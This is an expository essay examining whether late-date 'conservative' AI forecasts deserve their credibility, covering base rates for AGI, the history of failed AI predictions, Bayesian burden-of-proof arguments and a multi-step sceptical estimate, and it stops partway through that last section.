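# The credibility of conservative AI forecasts: base rates, social signalling and the cost of error

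## What "conservative" means in an AI forecast

AI forecasting means predicting what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do and when, and how economies and societies will change as a result. Academics, AI companies, research groups and prediction websites produce these forecasts, and governments, investors and people choosing careers plan around them. The predicted dates differ by decades. In November 2026, some well-informed people expected AI to take over the work of AI research within about a year, while others thought the full automation of human work was equally likely to come before or after 2040.

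People often call the later dates "conservative", usually as praise, because a conservative estimate sounds like one that a careful person has checked. Whether late dates deserve the praise depends on the evidence and on what "conservative" means, and forecasters use the word in at least five ways.

### Capabilities, impacts and dates

A capability forecast predicts what AI systems will be able to do by a given date. An impact forecast predicts what AI will do to jobs, output, science or safety, which also depends on how people adopt it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) allow that AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years because of regulation and safety risks. Someone could therefore consistently expect superb drug-designing software by 2028 and few extra cures before the mid-2030s. More generally, Kapoor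 and colleagues expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but expect the speed of human and organisational change to determine how fast society transforms. This view builds on Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which counts electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. When an AI system passes a test years ahead of schedule, the result is direct evidence against a slow capability forecast but only weak evidence against a slow impact forecast.

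A timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which some level of AI will arrive. The philosopher Toby Ord's essay *Broad Timelines* (2026), written for the research group Forethought, works through one from Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. That timeline covers the arrival of AI that matches top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. The numbers date from spring 2026, and Kokotajlo has since moved to earlier dates. The median was 2030, so Kokotajlo thought arrival before then as likely as arrival after. The 10th percentile was 2027, meaning a one in ten chance that such AI would exist by then. The 90th percentile was some time after 2050, leaving a one in ten chance for even later dates. The most likely single year, the mode, was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then because so much of the probability lay in a long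 tail of later years.

When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 27% chance, about 27 in every 100 of them happen. If 2028 passes with no such AI, the 27% forecast has not failed, because it gave that outcome a 73% chance.

Readers often misunderstand the year named in a forecast. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described month by month how superhuman AI might arrive, and many people took the title for a prediction. The authors later added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year when they published and that their medians were somewhat later. Ord remarks that academics hope people will hear a named year as a median, while most people hear it as the date when they may start complaining if the event hasn't happened.

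### Five meanings of the word

"Conservative" most commonly means *later* or *less*. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that an exponential curve may be "too conservative", meaning that it rises too slowly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) calls the general public "more conservative" than experts because the public expects AI to have a smaller impact. In this sense, the word only describes a forecast relative to others. Ord relays Helen Toner's observation that before ChatGPT, a "short" timeline meant something like 10 to 20 years, and that many staunch defenders of "long" timelines now give about that figure. An unchanged forecast can therefore become conservative as other forecasts shift.

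Another meaning is *close to the status quo*. Armstrong, Green and Graefe (2015), in *Golden rule of forecasting*, started from the idea that an uncertain forecaster should reduce the amount of change in the forecast, but found that it contradicted itself. If a poor country has just removed its barriers to trade and investment, they argue, cutting its growth forecast is not conservative, because what economists know supports forecasting a larger change. They instead define a conservative forecast as one consistent with cumulative knowledge about the present and the past. They also require evidence from anyone who says that things are different now, including those who forecast fast change, and cite investors in tulip bulbs and dot-com stocks who said it and lost money.

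For AI, "status quo" can mean a level (what systems do today) or a rate (how fast they have been improving). Someone who predicts that AI in 2030 will be much like AI in 2026 stays close to the present level but is also predicting that the trend will break. Appealing to cumulative knowledge does not settle the argument either. Armstrong and colleagues use their own rule to dismiss the warming forecasts of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which climate scientists would say are themselves the cumulative knowledge. In support, they cite an audit by two of them that found violations of 72 out of 89 forecasting principles.

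Some people call a forecast conservative when it rests on few contestable assumptions. They trust measured trends over chains of argument, and for a long time this favoured late dates because the case for early ones consisted mostly of arguments. Measured trends can now support early dates too. Lifland and colleagues extended the recent rate of AI progress in a straight line, with no further acceleration, and reached automated AI research by the end of 2027. An exponential curve fitted to workers' own reports of how much AI speeds up their work gave the middle of 2028. Both forecasts make few assumptions, but those assumptions could be wrong. The self-reports may be too optimistic, as Lifland and colleagues concede, and whatever drives the trend has to continue. The data may also measure the wrong thing. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily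 checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones, and in their first trials expert reviewers flatly rejected the research papers that AI agents wrote. A preference for few assumptions cannot determine a date until the dispute over what to measure is settled.

A fourth meaning of "conservative" is *wide uncertainty*. Ord argues for a broad distribution because experts disagree and nobody has the evidence to pin down the year. Ord's forecast is for AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned (pursuing goals its makers did not intend) and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. The 10th percentile is 3 years away, the 90th is 100 years away, and the median is 2038. Although the median is twelve years off, Ord gives about a one in five chance to the next five years. Wide uncertainty spreads probability toward both earlier and later dates, so a person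 who reasons "nobody knows, so it won't be soon" has narrowed the distribution by ruling out the early dates.

Engineers use the word differently again. A conservative bridge designer assumes a heavy load, probably heavier than any the bridge will ever carry, because a collapse is far worse than some wasted steel. For a government preparing safeguards against dangerous AI, the equivalent of a heavy load is early arrival, which leaves the least time to prepare. Two officials could therefore both call their dates conservative when one plans for 2028, in the engineer's sense, and the other gives 2050, in the ordinary forecaster's sense.

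In the engineer's sense, a conservative plan may assume fast or slow progress, depending on who stands to lose. A company that borrows heavily to build data centres goes bankrupt if demand comes late, so its conservative plan assumes slow progress. A design load is also different from a forecast. An engineer who plans for a column of fully laden lorries does not expect one tomorrow, and would mislead people by reporting it as the traffic forecast.

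From here on, "conservative forecast" means a forecast of slower progress or later arrival than the alternatives. The other senses are always labelled.

### How a forecast earns credibility

Being conservative in any of these senses does not make a forecast accurate. Forecasters earn credibility by making predictions that other people can check against what happens. A common measure of error is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A 27% forecast scores about 0.07 if the event does not happen and about 0.53 if it does, while answering 50% to every question always scores 0.25.

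Calibration is another test, but a weak one on its own. If it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days will be wet. Good forecasters also give higher probabilities of rain on wet days than on dry ones.

*Forecasting* (2020), a broad survey of the field's theory and practice, argues that a forecaster's accuracy means little unless it is compared with that of a simple rule. Meteorologists have to improve on the rule that tomorrow's weather will be the same as today's. In the stock market, the rule that tomorrow's price will equal today's beats the great majority of professionals. A skill score expresses the comparison as one minus the ratio of the forecaster's average error to the rule's average error. A positive score means that the forecaster was more accurate than the rule.

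The two obvious simple rules for forecasting AI, "no change" and "the trend continues", give very different answers. A person who says every January that human-level AI will not arrive that year will be right every year until it does, and will build an excellent record using only the "no change" rule. To show skill, a forecaster who expects slow progress must also beat the trend rule on questions where the two rules differ. A forecaster who expects acceleration must beat the trend rule too. The survey adds that systematic methods, whoever uses them, extend established patterns and need those patterns to hold fairly constant over the forecast period.

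Long-range dates are hard to assess this way because nobody can score a median of 2050 for several decades. Until then, the forecaster's credibility has to rest on nearer questions that have already resolved, and those results support the long-range forecast only to the extent that the two kinds of question are alike.

### The spread of views in late 2026

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported timelines only slightly shorter than before. By 10 November everyone who wrote the project's next update thought that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed things down. The term refers roughly to the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that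 AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Three days later the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel announced a change of mind in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026). Earlier in the year Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away, but now expected AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays Patel's summary that Christiano, an AI researcher, saw a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, absent any slowdown. Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind expected slower progress. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gave a 10–20% chance of a runaway burst of software progress over the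 next three years, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's median for full automation was 2040. The panels that the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in April and May had longer timelines still. The institute defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster (a person selected for top accuracy in forecasting tournaments) in 2047.

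The figures are not directly comparable. Automating AI research means automating one occupation, whereas full automation means automating all of them, so a person could expect the first in 2027 and the second in 2040. The institute's dates also need adjusting because they assume that AGI arrives before 2100. Its median expert gave that an 80% chance, which implies roughly a 40% chance (half of 80%) of AGI by 2050, so the unconditional median is later than 2050.

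The early end of the range also depends heavily on one piece of evidence. Lifland and colleagues say they were influenced most by an estimate from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. From this Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI itself was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive of their August forecasts had given less than a 4% chance of that speedup by November. If the estimate is right, some of the forecasters who expected the fastest progress were still underestimating it three months earlier. The late end of the range has been moving too. Ord's essay for Forethought gives Erdil's earlier median for the full automation of remote work as 2045, and in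 a 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast Erdil said this meant automating "literally everything" that can be done remotely.

### The argument against the slow default

The case against treating late dates as the sober starting point has four premises and a conclusion.

1. People give slow forecasts more credence by default and ask forecasts of fast progress to prove themselves.
2. Neither base rates (how often comparable things have happened before) nor the record of scored forecasts supports that preference.
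3. Social reward explains it: a late date makes its author look serious, and an early one invites ridicule.
4. Underestimating AI progress costs more than overestimating it by the same amount.

Therefore the default should change.

Any of the premises could be false even if the others are true. Later dates may not be the respectable default everywhere. Inside an AI company, an early date may be more respectable. The writer Benjamin Todd reports that when he argued in March 2025 that AGI had a significant chance of arriving by 2030, many readers accused him of buying into the hype of AI chief executives. This anecdote fits the premise that later dates are the default, but a general claim about credence needs more evidence.

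In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts and found that nearly everyone had underestimated progress, superforecasters most of all. But base rates from a century of technology could still favour slower progress over the longer run, in which case forecasting slow progress by default would be sound despite the errors of those 18 months.

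The social explanation is independent of both points. People can say true things because it wins them approval, so proof that predicting late dates brings prestige would not show that the dates are wrong. Slow forecasts could also be overrated for a reason unrelated to prestige, such as the habit of expecting next year to resemble this one.

The harm a forecasting error would do is a separate question from how well calibrated the forecast is. Suppose that conservative forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but an early arrival would be disastrous for an unprepared government. The government should then prepare for early arrival without changing any of its probabilities. Conservative forecasts could also be badly calibrated even if overreacting would do as much harm as being unprepared.

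"Default" in the conclusion therefore means both the probability a person starts from, which base rates and track records help determine, and the plan a person follows when unsure, which depends partly on the consequences of error. The social explanation isn't needed for either. It is included to answer the obvious objection that so many careful people would be unlikely to prefer late dates without good reason.

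## What base rates say about slow and fast progress

The most familiar argument for slow AI forecasts relies on the base rate of past predictions. Researchers have promised human-level AI since the 1950s, and it has not arrived by any of the promised dates that have passed, so on this argument people should discount current predictions. The argument concerns what AI can do, not its effects on the economy. Its strength depends on what the early researchers predicted and on whether old AI predictions are the right comparison for new ones.

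### The promises of 1956 to 1973

AI research is usually dated from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. In a talk the next year, Herbert Simon, one of the field's pioneers, said that machines that think, learn and create already existed, and that "in a visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind does. He gave no date for this, but he predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would write music that critics took seriously. A computer first beat a reigning world chess champion in a match in 1997.

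Marvin Minsky, another pioneer, said in 1961 that machines might surpass human general intelligence "within our lifetime". In 1967 he wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines able to design better machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress in 1978. By 1970 he had moved the date to 1994, give or take ten years.

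In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) tracked down many early AI predictions and read them in context. He puts the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973, and finds that people commonly exaggerate how extreme it was. Simon's most quoted line, from 1960, is that machines would be capable within twenty years "of doing any work that a man can do". But in the same passage Simon expected people to keep their advantage in some manual jobs, in running some kinds of machinery and in face-to-face service, so it isn't clear that he was predicting human-level AI.

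Minsky may never have made his most notorious prediction. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human in three to eight years, but he vehemently denied saying it. The same article called Alan Turing "Ronald" and described the Stanford robot Shakey as ready to roam the moon for months without instructions, when Shakey could barely get down a straight corridor.

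The famous optimists weren't typical either. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI, 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% in more than 50 years.

The disappointment still cost the field a lot of money. In 1966 an American advisory committee found that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text and that none was likely soon, and the government cancelled its funding for translation projects. The British government ended support for AI research at all but two universities on the basis of James Lighthill's 1973 report. Muehlhauser's view is that most researchers had by then realised how hard human-level AI would be, and that few of them discussed it as a medium-term prospect afterwards.

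The boom of the early 1980s was in expert systems, programs that captured specialists' decision-making for one limited task. The computer maker DEC used one, called R1, to configure customers' orders, and by 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. The industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988, then slumped. Muehlhauser knew of only three published individual predictions of human-level AI between 1971 and 1992, and all three extrapolated computer power and had little to do with expert systems. The boom is mainly an example of mistaken forecasts about AI's impact, because people overestimated how much work a limited technology could take over. Overprediction of human-level AI looks more like a single episode among a small group of founders than a recurring pattern in the field.

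Some people at the time rightly doubted the optimistic forecasts without using a base rate. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, suggested in 1961 that translation and pattern recognition might need a different type of computer, one whose individual components had no simple, describable function. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the methods of the day in 1965, and Muehlhauser judges his critique largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. Muehlhauser guesses that an outsider who spent under 15 hours studying the field might well have believed Simon and Minsky, while one who spent more than 40 would probably have sided with the doubters. But Shannon doesn't fit neatly on either side, because he also wrote in 1963 that people extrapolate in straight lines while technology tends to grow exponentially, so that "our prophecies, more often than not, are far too conservative".

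### What the collected predictions can support

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong (not the Armstrong of the golden rule) and Sotala took 95 dated predictions and reduced each to a single year. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 they classed as non-expert. The pattern was much the same among the 15 predictions that had already failed. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than non-experts, and that recent predictions probably shared the faults of the failed ones.

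Neither conclusion has held up well. Grace (2016) explains in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column in the spreadsheet. It recorded how a person had arrived at a prediction, not whether that person was an expert, and five people, including Good, appeared in both of the groups being compared. Armstrong and Sotala accept the correction. When Armstrong sorted the predictions again, 54% of those from researchers working specifically on AGI fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of those from other AI researchers. The people who chose to work on AGI were more optimistic, which is a reason to allow for self-selection when they give a date.

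AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* describes a subtler flaw in the comparison with failed predictions. Suppose that for thirty years a third of forecasters have said "ten years", a third "twenty" and a third "thirty". By the end, many of the ten-year forecasts have failed and hardly any of the thirty-year ones have, so the failed forecasts will tend to be shorter than the whole collection even though forecasters' habits haven't changed. If the failed forecasts and the whole collection look alike, habits must have changed. When AI Impacts compared predictions directly by date, it found that those from before and after 2000 were very similar. But the six from before 1980 were all shorter than the median of 30 years, which would happen by chance less than 2% of the time.

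Any failure rate taken from such a list also has a more basic problem. Until human-level AI arrives, every prediction that has come due is wrong, however well its author reasoned, so a failure rate of 100% shows only that AGI hasn't arrived. The typical prediction in AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, an edited version of the same collection, was for the mid-2030s, so more than half have yet to come due. Many older forecasts can never be scored. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) found that forecasters often stated their long-range predictions too imprecisely to judge, and Simon's "visible future" is a fair example.

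The history justifies giving little weight to anyone's unsupported claim about the date. But rejecting all the confident early dates is not a reason to believe a late one. That reason would have to come from some other comparison.

### Rival reference classes

An insurer estimating the chance that a 60-year-old smoker who runs marathons will die this year could use the death rate for 60-year-olds, for smokers or for marathon runners, and would get a different answer from each. Narrowing the class to people exactly like this one leaves only the person in question, which gives no death rate to use. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, because the probability of an event depends on which set of past cases it is grouped with. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that defining probabilities as degrees of belief instead of frequencies doesn't avoid the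 problem.

Advanced AI can go into at least four classes, and they point in different directions.

| Reference class | What has happened in it | What it suggests for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Past promises of human-level AI | Every one that came due was wrong | Discount confident dates |
| Technologies in general | Most have had roughly flat costs | Expect slow improvement |
| Technologies with a steady exponential record | Improvement continued at a similar rate | Extend the trend |
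| Years of AI research without AGI | No success so far | A low chance each year, but not a negligible one |

Solar power is one of the technologies with a steady record of exponential progress, and slow forecasts for it did very badly. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) examined 2,905 projections by nine teams of modellers of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projection was a fall of 2.6% a year, and none reached 6%. Costs actually fell by 15% a year. Over the decade, solar became about 80% cheaper, compared with about 23% under the average projection.

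The modellers did not intend these as forecasts, but their models inform the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and guide climate policy. Their error came partly from limits they had added by hand. Many assumed that solar costs could never fall below a certain floor, and costs fell below one floor after another. They also capped how quickly panels could be installed. Each limit must have seemed prudent, but they all pushed the results toward slower progress. A 2010 forecast that simply applied Wright's law, under which costs fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles, was far more accurate.

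Way and colleagues stress that the vast majority of technologies show no trend of falling costs, so we can't conclude that slow technology forecasts usually fail. After inflation, fossil fuels cost about what they did 140 years ago. Carbon capture has not become cheaper in 50 years of commercial use, and nuclear power has become more expensive. But a forecaster can often tell from the data which group a technology belongs to. Researchers tested the forecasting method on 50 technologies by making about 6,000 forecasts from past dates, using only the data available at the time. For forecasts up to 20 years ahead, the errors were about as large as the method had predicted.

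AI can reasonably be placed among the technologies that improve exponentially, since several measures of its progress have risen steadily, but it fits that class only loosely. Intelligence has no agreed unit comparable to the cost of electricity for solar power, and a smooth curve on one measure doesn't show what level would correspond to AGI. Under Wright's law, moreover, costs fall exponentially only while production grows exponentially. If something similar holds for AI, the trend will last as long as the money and computing power devoted to it keep growing exponentially.

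Armstrong and Sotala distinguish "grind", where progress follows from enough work and money, from "insight", where it depends on a new idea. People predict grind fairly well and insight badly. Their example of an insight whose timing nobody could predict is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Solar power is a good comparison for AGI if the remaining work is grind, but an old mathematical conjecture is a better one if AGI needs a missing idea. People appeal to base rates in the hope of avoiding a view about how AI works, but they need such a view to choose the reference class.

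People often say that fast progress is unlikely "on the outside view" without choosing a reference class. The phrase originally meant forecasting from the statistics of similar cases and ignoring the details of the present one. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, objected that it had come to cover trend extrapolation, deference to crowds, intuitive corrections for bias and the feeling that an idea sounds like science fiction. Kokotajlo guessed from remembered conversations that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class at all. The figure is rough, but the complaint is sound. Good evidence supports forecasting from reference classes, and giving a hunch the same name makes it seem better supported than it is. Forecasters of fast progress can make this mistake too, because an extrapolated trend is not a reference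 class either. Kokotajlo recommended dropping the phrase and naming the specific method used.

### Counting the years without AGI

Kokotajlo's example of the proper use is Davidson (2021), *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, which is the most careful attempt at a base rate for AGI. AGI here means software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. Davidson tries to calculate a prior, meaning the probability a person gives to a claim before considering the specific evidence. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since heard only how much effort was going into AI research and that AGI had not arrived. He then estimates the probability that this person, at the end of 2020, should give to AGI arriving by the end of 2036.

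The simplest estimate uses a rule that Pierre-Simon Laplace applied to the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. It assumes that each trial has the same unknown chance of success, and that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start. After n failures and no successes, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(n + 2). If each year since 1956 is a trial in which AGI could be achieved, there had been 64 failures by the end of 2020, so the chance for 2021 is 1/66. The chance of failure in all sixteen years from 2021 to 2036 is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, which cancels to 65/81, or about 80%. The chance of AGI by 2036 is therefore about 20%.

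Davidson rejects this rule because it gives a probability of 1/2 when there have been no failures yet. In 1956 it would have implied a 50% chance of AGI within a year and 91% within ten years, but ambitious research projects rarely succeed that quickly. Davidson instead uses comparable projects to choose the first-trial probability, which is the chance of success in the first year. If that probability is 1/N, then on Davidson's preferred settings the chance of success in the next year after n failures is 1/(N + n), and the chance of success at some point in the next m years is m/(N + n + m − 1). Davidson's central choice for the first-trial probability is 1/300. After 64 failures, the chance of success in the sixteen years to 2036 is therefore 16/(300 + 64 + 16 − 1), which is 16/379, or 4.2%.

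These formulas measure how much the decades of failure should count. After 64 years, someone who started at 1/300 should have come down only to 1/364, while someone who started at Laplace's 1/2 should have dropped to 1/66. Past failure is therefore strong evidence against the expectations Simon encouraged, but weak evidence against an initial expectation that the job would be long. Davidson concludes that a probability below about 5% for AGI by 2036 has to come mainly from a belief, held before AI research began, that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

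By the same arithmetic, a forecaster whose predicted date for AI keeps receding may be updating correctly, which weakens the criticism in the joke that AI is always twenty years away. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the median wait rose from 299 years in 1956 to 363 years at the end of 2020. AI Impacts makes a similar point about predictions that stay the same distance ahead.

The forecast now depends on the first-trial probability of 1/300. Davidson drew this figure from four reference classes, and calls all four arguments fairly weak. The table shows the first-trial probability suggested by each class and the chance of AGI by 2036 that the formula then gives.

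| Reference class | First-trial probability | AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious research field is trying to build | 1/3000 at the very least, 1/300 on a cautious estimate, 1/50 on an optimistic one | 0.5%, 4.2%, 12% |
| Major technologies that research fields were trying to build in 2020 | below 1/100, or below 1/300 on a stricter reading | below 8.9%, or below 4.2% |
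| Developments that transformed work and society | below 1/130 | below 7.7% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | 6.4% |

Davidson finds the ambitious technologies most informative and the conjectures least, although the conjectures have the best data. Davidson lists 11 ambitious technologies, with a median completion time of 75 years. AI research turns 75 in 2031, but the list contains only successes, so the median is weak evidence that AI research will succeed by then. The figure for transformative developments assumes that there have been two in history.

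Counting calendar years also treats 1960, when few people worked on AI, the same as 2020. Davidson tried counting each 1% increase in total researcher-years so far as one trial instead. American research had grown by about 4.3% a year, but the number of AI papers had been growing by about 11% a year, so each year contains more trials. This raises the central estimate from 4% to 8%.

When a trial is defined as a 1% increase in the largest amount of computing power used to develop an AI system, the estimate rises again, to 15%. This is partly because computing was getting cheaper while budgets grew, and partly because the count of failures may start later. If AGI needs roughly the computing power of a human brain, nobody could have built it in 1970, so the failures of that decade are uninformative and most of the 64 failures drop out of the count.

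Davidson combines all three ways of counting, reserves some probability for AGI being impossible, and estimates an overall 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs that Davidson finds plausible give 1% to 18% by 2036. Holden Karnofsky later used these priors in the debate over who bears the burden of proof.

A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, objected that nobody can say what the "first trial" of building AGI was, let alone give it a sensible probability, and called the framework useless. Davidson concedes that a constant chance per trial is unrealistic, but found that models in which researchers have to complete several steps in order gave yearly chances within a factor of two of the simple version's after a few decades. The objection to the first-trial probability is harder to answer, since Davidson's four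 classes support values that differ by a factor of 60.

The isolated forecaster also never sees an AI system. Davidson deliberately left out that evidence, and thought in 2021 that the omission made the near-term figures too high because the best systems were far from AGI. By late 2026, the omission probably makes them too low. If 2026 ends without AGI, the calendar-year formula gives a 10/379, or 2.6%, chance of AGI in the ten years to 2036, down from the 4.2% it gave six years earlier, even though AI systems have improved enormously since then.

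### What is left to the choice of class

A person needs extreme starting assumptions to get a probability much below 1% for AGI by 2036, so base rates alone don't justify dismissing the idea as absurd. But even the top of Davidson's range, 18%, makes AGI by then unlikely. Base rates therefore give some support to conservative capability forecasts, at least for someone who hasn't yet looked at what AI systems can do.

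Base rates don't determine where in the range to start, and the choice matters a great deal once evidence comes in. Suppose three people agree on what has happened in AI since 2020, and that it was twenty times as likely if AGI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, each multiplies their starting odds by twenty. The one who started at 18% is now at 81%, the one who started at 8% is at 63%, and the one who started at 1% is at 17%.

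## Who has to prove their case

People who disagree about starting probabilities often argue about who has the burden of proof. A court has to reach a verdict, so the burden decides who loses when the evidence is balanced. A forecaster can instead report whatever probability the evidence supports. In forecasting, a heavy burden of proof therefore means a low starting probability, which only strong evidence can raise enough to make the claim likely.

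Bayes' rule measures the strength of evidence by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times as likely the evidence is if the claim is true as if it is false. The three people who multiplied their starting odds by twenty had evidence with a likelihood ratio of 20. A prior of 1% is odds of 1 to 99, and a prior of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 raises these to 10 to 99 and 10 to 9, or probabilities of 9% and 53%.

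| Likelihood ratio | Starting from 1% | Starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 25% |
| 10 | 9% | 53% |
| 30 | 23% | 77% |
| 100 | 50% | 92% |

To reach any given conclusion, a person who starts at 1% needs evidence 11 times as strong as the evidence needed by a person who starts at 10%. The two can settle their disagreement only by asking why they started where they did, or by waiting for evidence so strong that the starting point stops mattering. A low prior is also a confident claim. Someone who gives AGI a 1% chance of arriving by some date is 99% sure that it won't, and needs a reason for that confidence.

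### Turning "that's too wild" into a prior

In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, estimated when AI could automate all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. He put the chance at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two in three by 2100. He had also felt the common reaction that such claims are too wild to believe, and he tried to work out the reason for it. He guessed that people who react this way usually have some simple way of looking at the matter that makes the claim very unlikely. Someone who says "my startup will be the next Google", for example, has to explain what sets it apart from all the other startups.

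Karnofsky thought there was a 15–30% chance that this is the most important century in history, because advanced AI might replace humans as the main force in world events and found a stable civilisation across the galaxy. The lowest prior he considered for this claim comes from counting centuries. Humans have existed for between 500 and 50,000 centuries. If the future is as long as the past, any given century has a chance of between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 of being the most important. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, the chance is below 1 in 10 million.

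Karnofsky replied that centuries aren't interchangeable. Civilisation is only about 10,000 years old, and the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all the time before them. If a galaxy-wide civilisation will probably begin within the next 1,000 centuries, each century has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being when it begins. Raising that to 15% still takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 180, and he accepted that a burden of proof remained. But that burden applies to the whole chain of claims, including the one about a galactic civilisation. A sceptic can reject the later claims and still accept the date for the AI, so the count of centuries is a poor objection to a capability forecast.

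The history of economic growth provides a better objection, though it applies to forecasts of AI's impact. The world economy has grown by a few per cent a year for two centuries, and AI of this kind might imply growth of 100% a year. Karnofsky found this objection reasonable, and it made him especially sceptical of dates before 2036, but he answered it by looking further back. Over thousands of years growth has mostly accelerated, and a model fitted to that longer history projects explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. The model's author warned readers to take the projection loosely, since it can't fully accommodate a change as sudden as the industrial revolution, and economists dispute whether the old data show steady acceleration at all. The long record therefore weakens the argument from 200 years of stable growth without establishing that growth will become explosive.

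Karnofsky thought past hype added little to the burden of proof, for the reasons given in Muehlhauser's history. Davidson's priors bear more directly on the date. Davidson put the chance of AGI at 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. Moving from those figures to Karnofsky's own requires evidence with likelihood ratios of about 1.3, 7 and 8 respectively. That burden is moderate, which is what Karnofsky meant when he denied that it was enormous. Someone who started at 1% for 2060 would need a ratio of 99 to reach his 50%.

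He also worried about rules that dismiss any claim that sounds wild or lacks expert consensus, because people who did live in the most important century would use them to conclude that they didn't. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a rule that misleads people in one century out of a thousand is very accurate. The rule is dangerous because of the harm that one mistake would do.

### Ten things that all have to happen

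Ted Sanders, an engineer at OpenAI, has argued that the burden of proof should fall on people who expect a dramatic change. Writing about the risk that AI will destroy humanity, he noted that nobody has built AGI, no cheap and easily copied technology has killed more than a million people, and no supply chain runs without human workers. A sceptic can point to this record, while anyone predicting a departure from it needs a model of why the future will be different. Sanders suspected that this is why people worried about AI rely on long theoretical arguments.

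His own best-known argument for scepticism also has many steps. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) listed ten events they considered necessary for transformative AGI and estimated the probability of each by 2043, assuming the earlier ones had happened. They defined transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all human work at human cost or less, which they took to mean under $25 an hour.

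| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies make cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power expands massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't derail the project | 70% | 0.7% |
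| AI itself doesn't cause a derailing delay | 90% | 0.7% |
| Wars don't derail it | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% | 0.4% |
| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% | 0.4% |

No single figure looks outlandish, and the arithmetic is correct. The probability that several things all happen is the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. The method also makes a forecaster spell out requirements, such as factories and robots, that are easy to forget when picturing a brilliant program.

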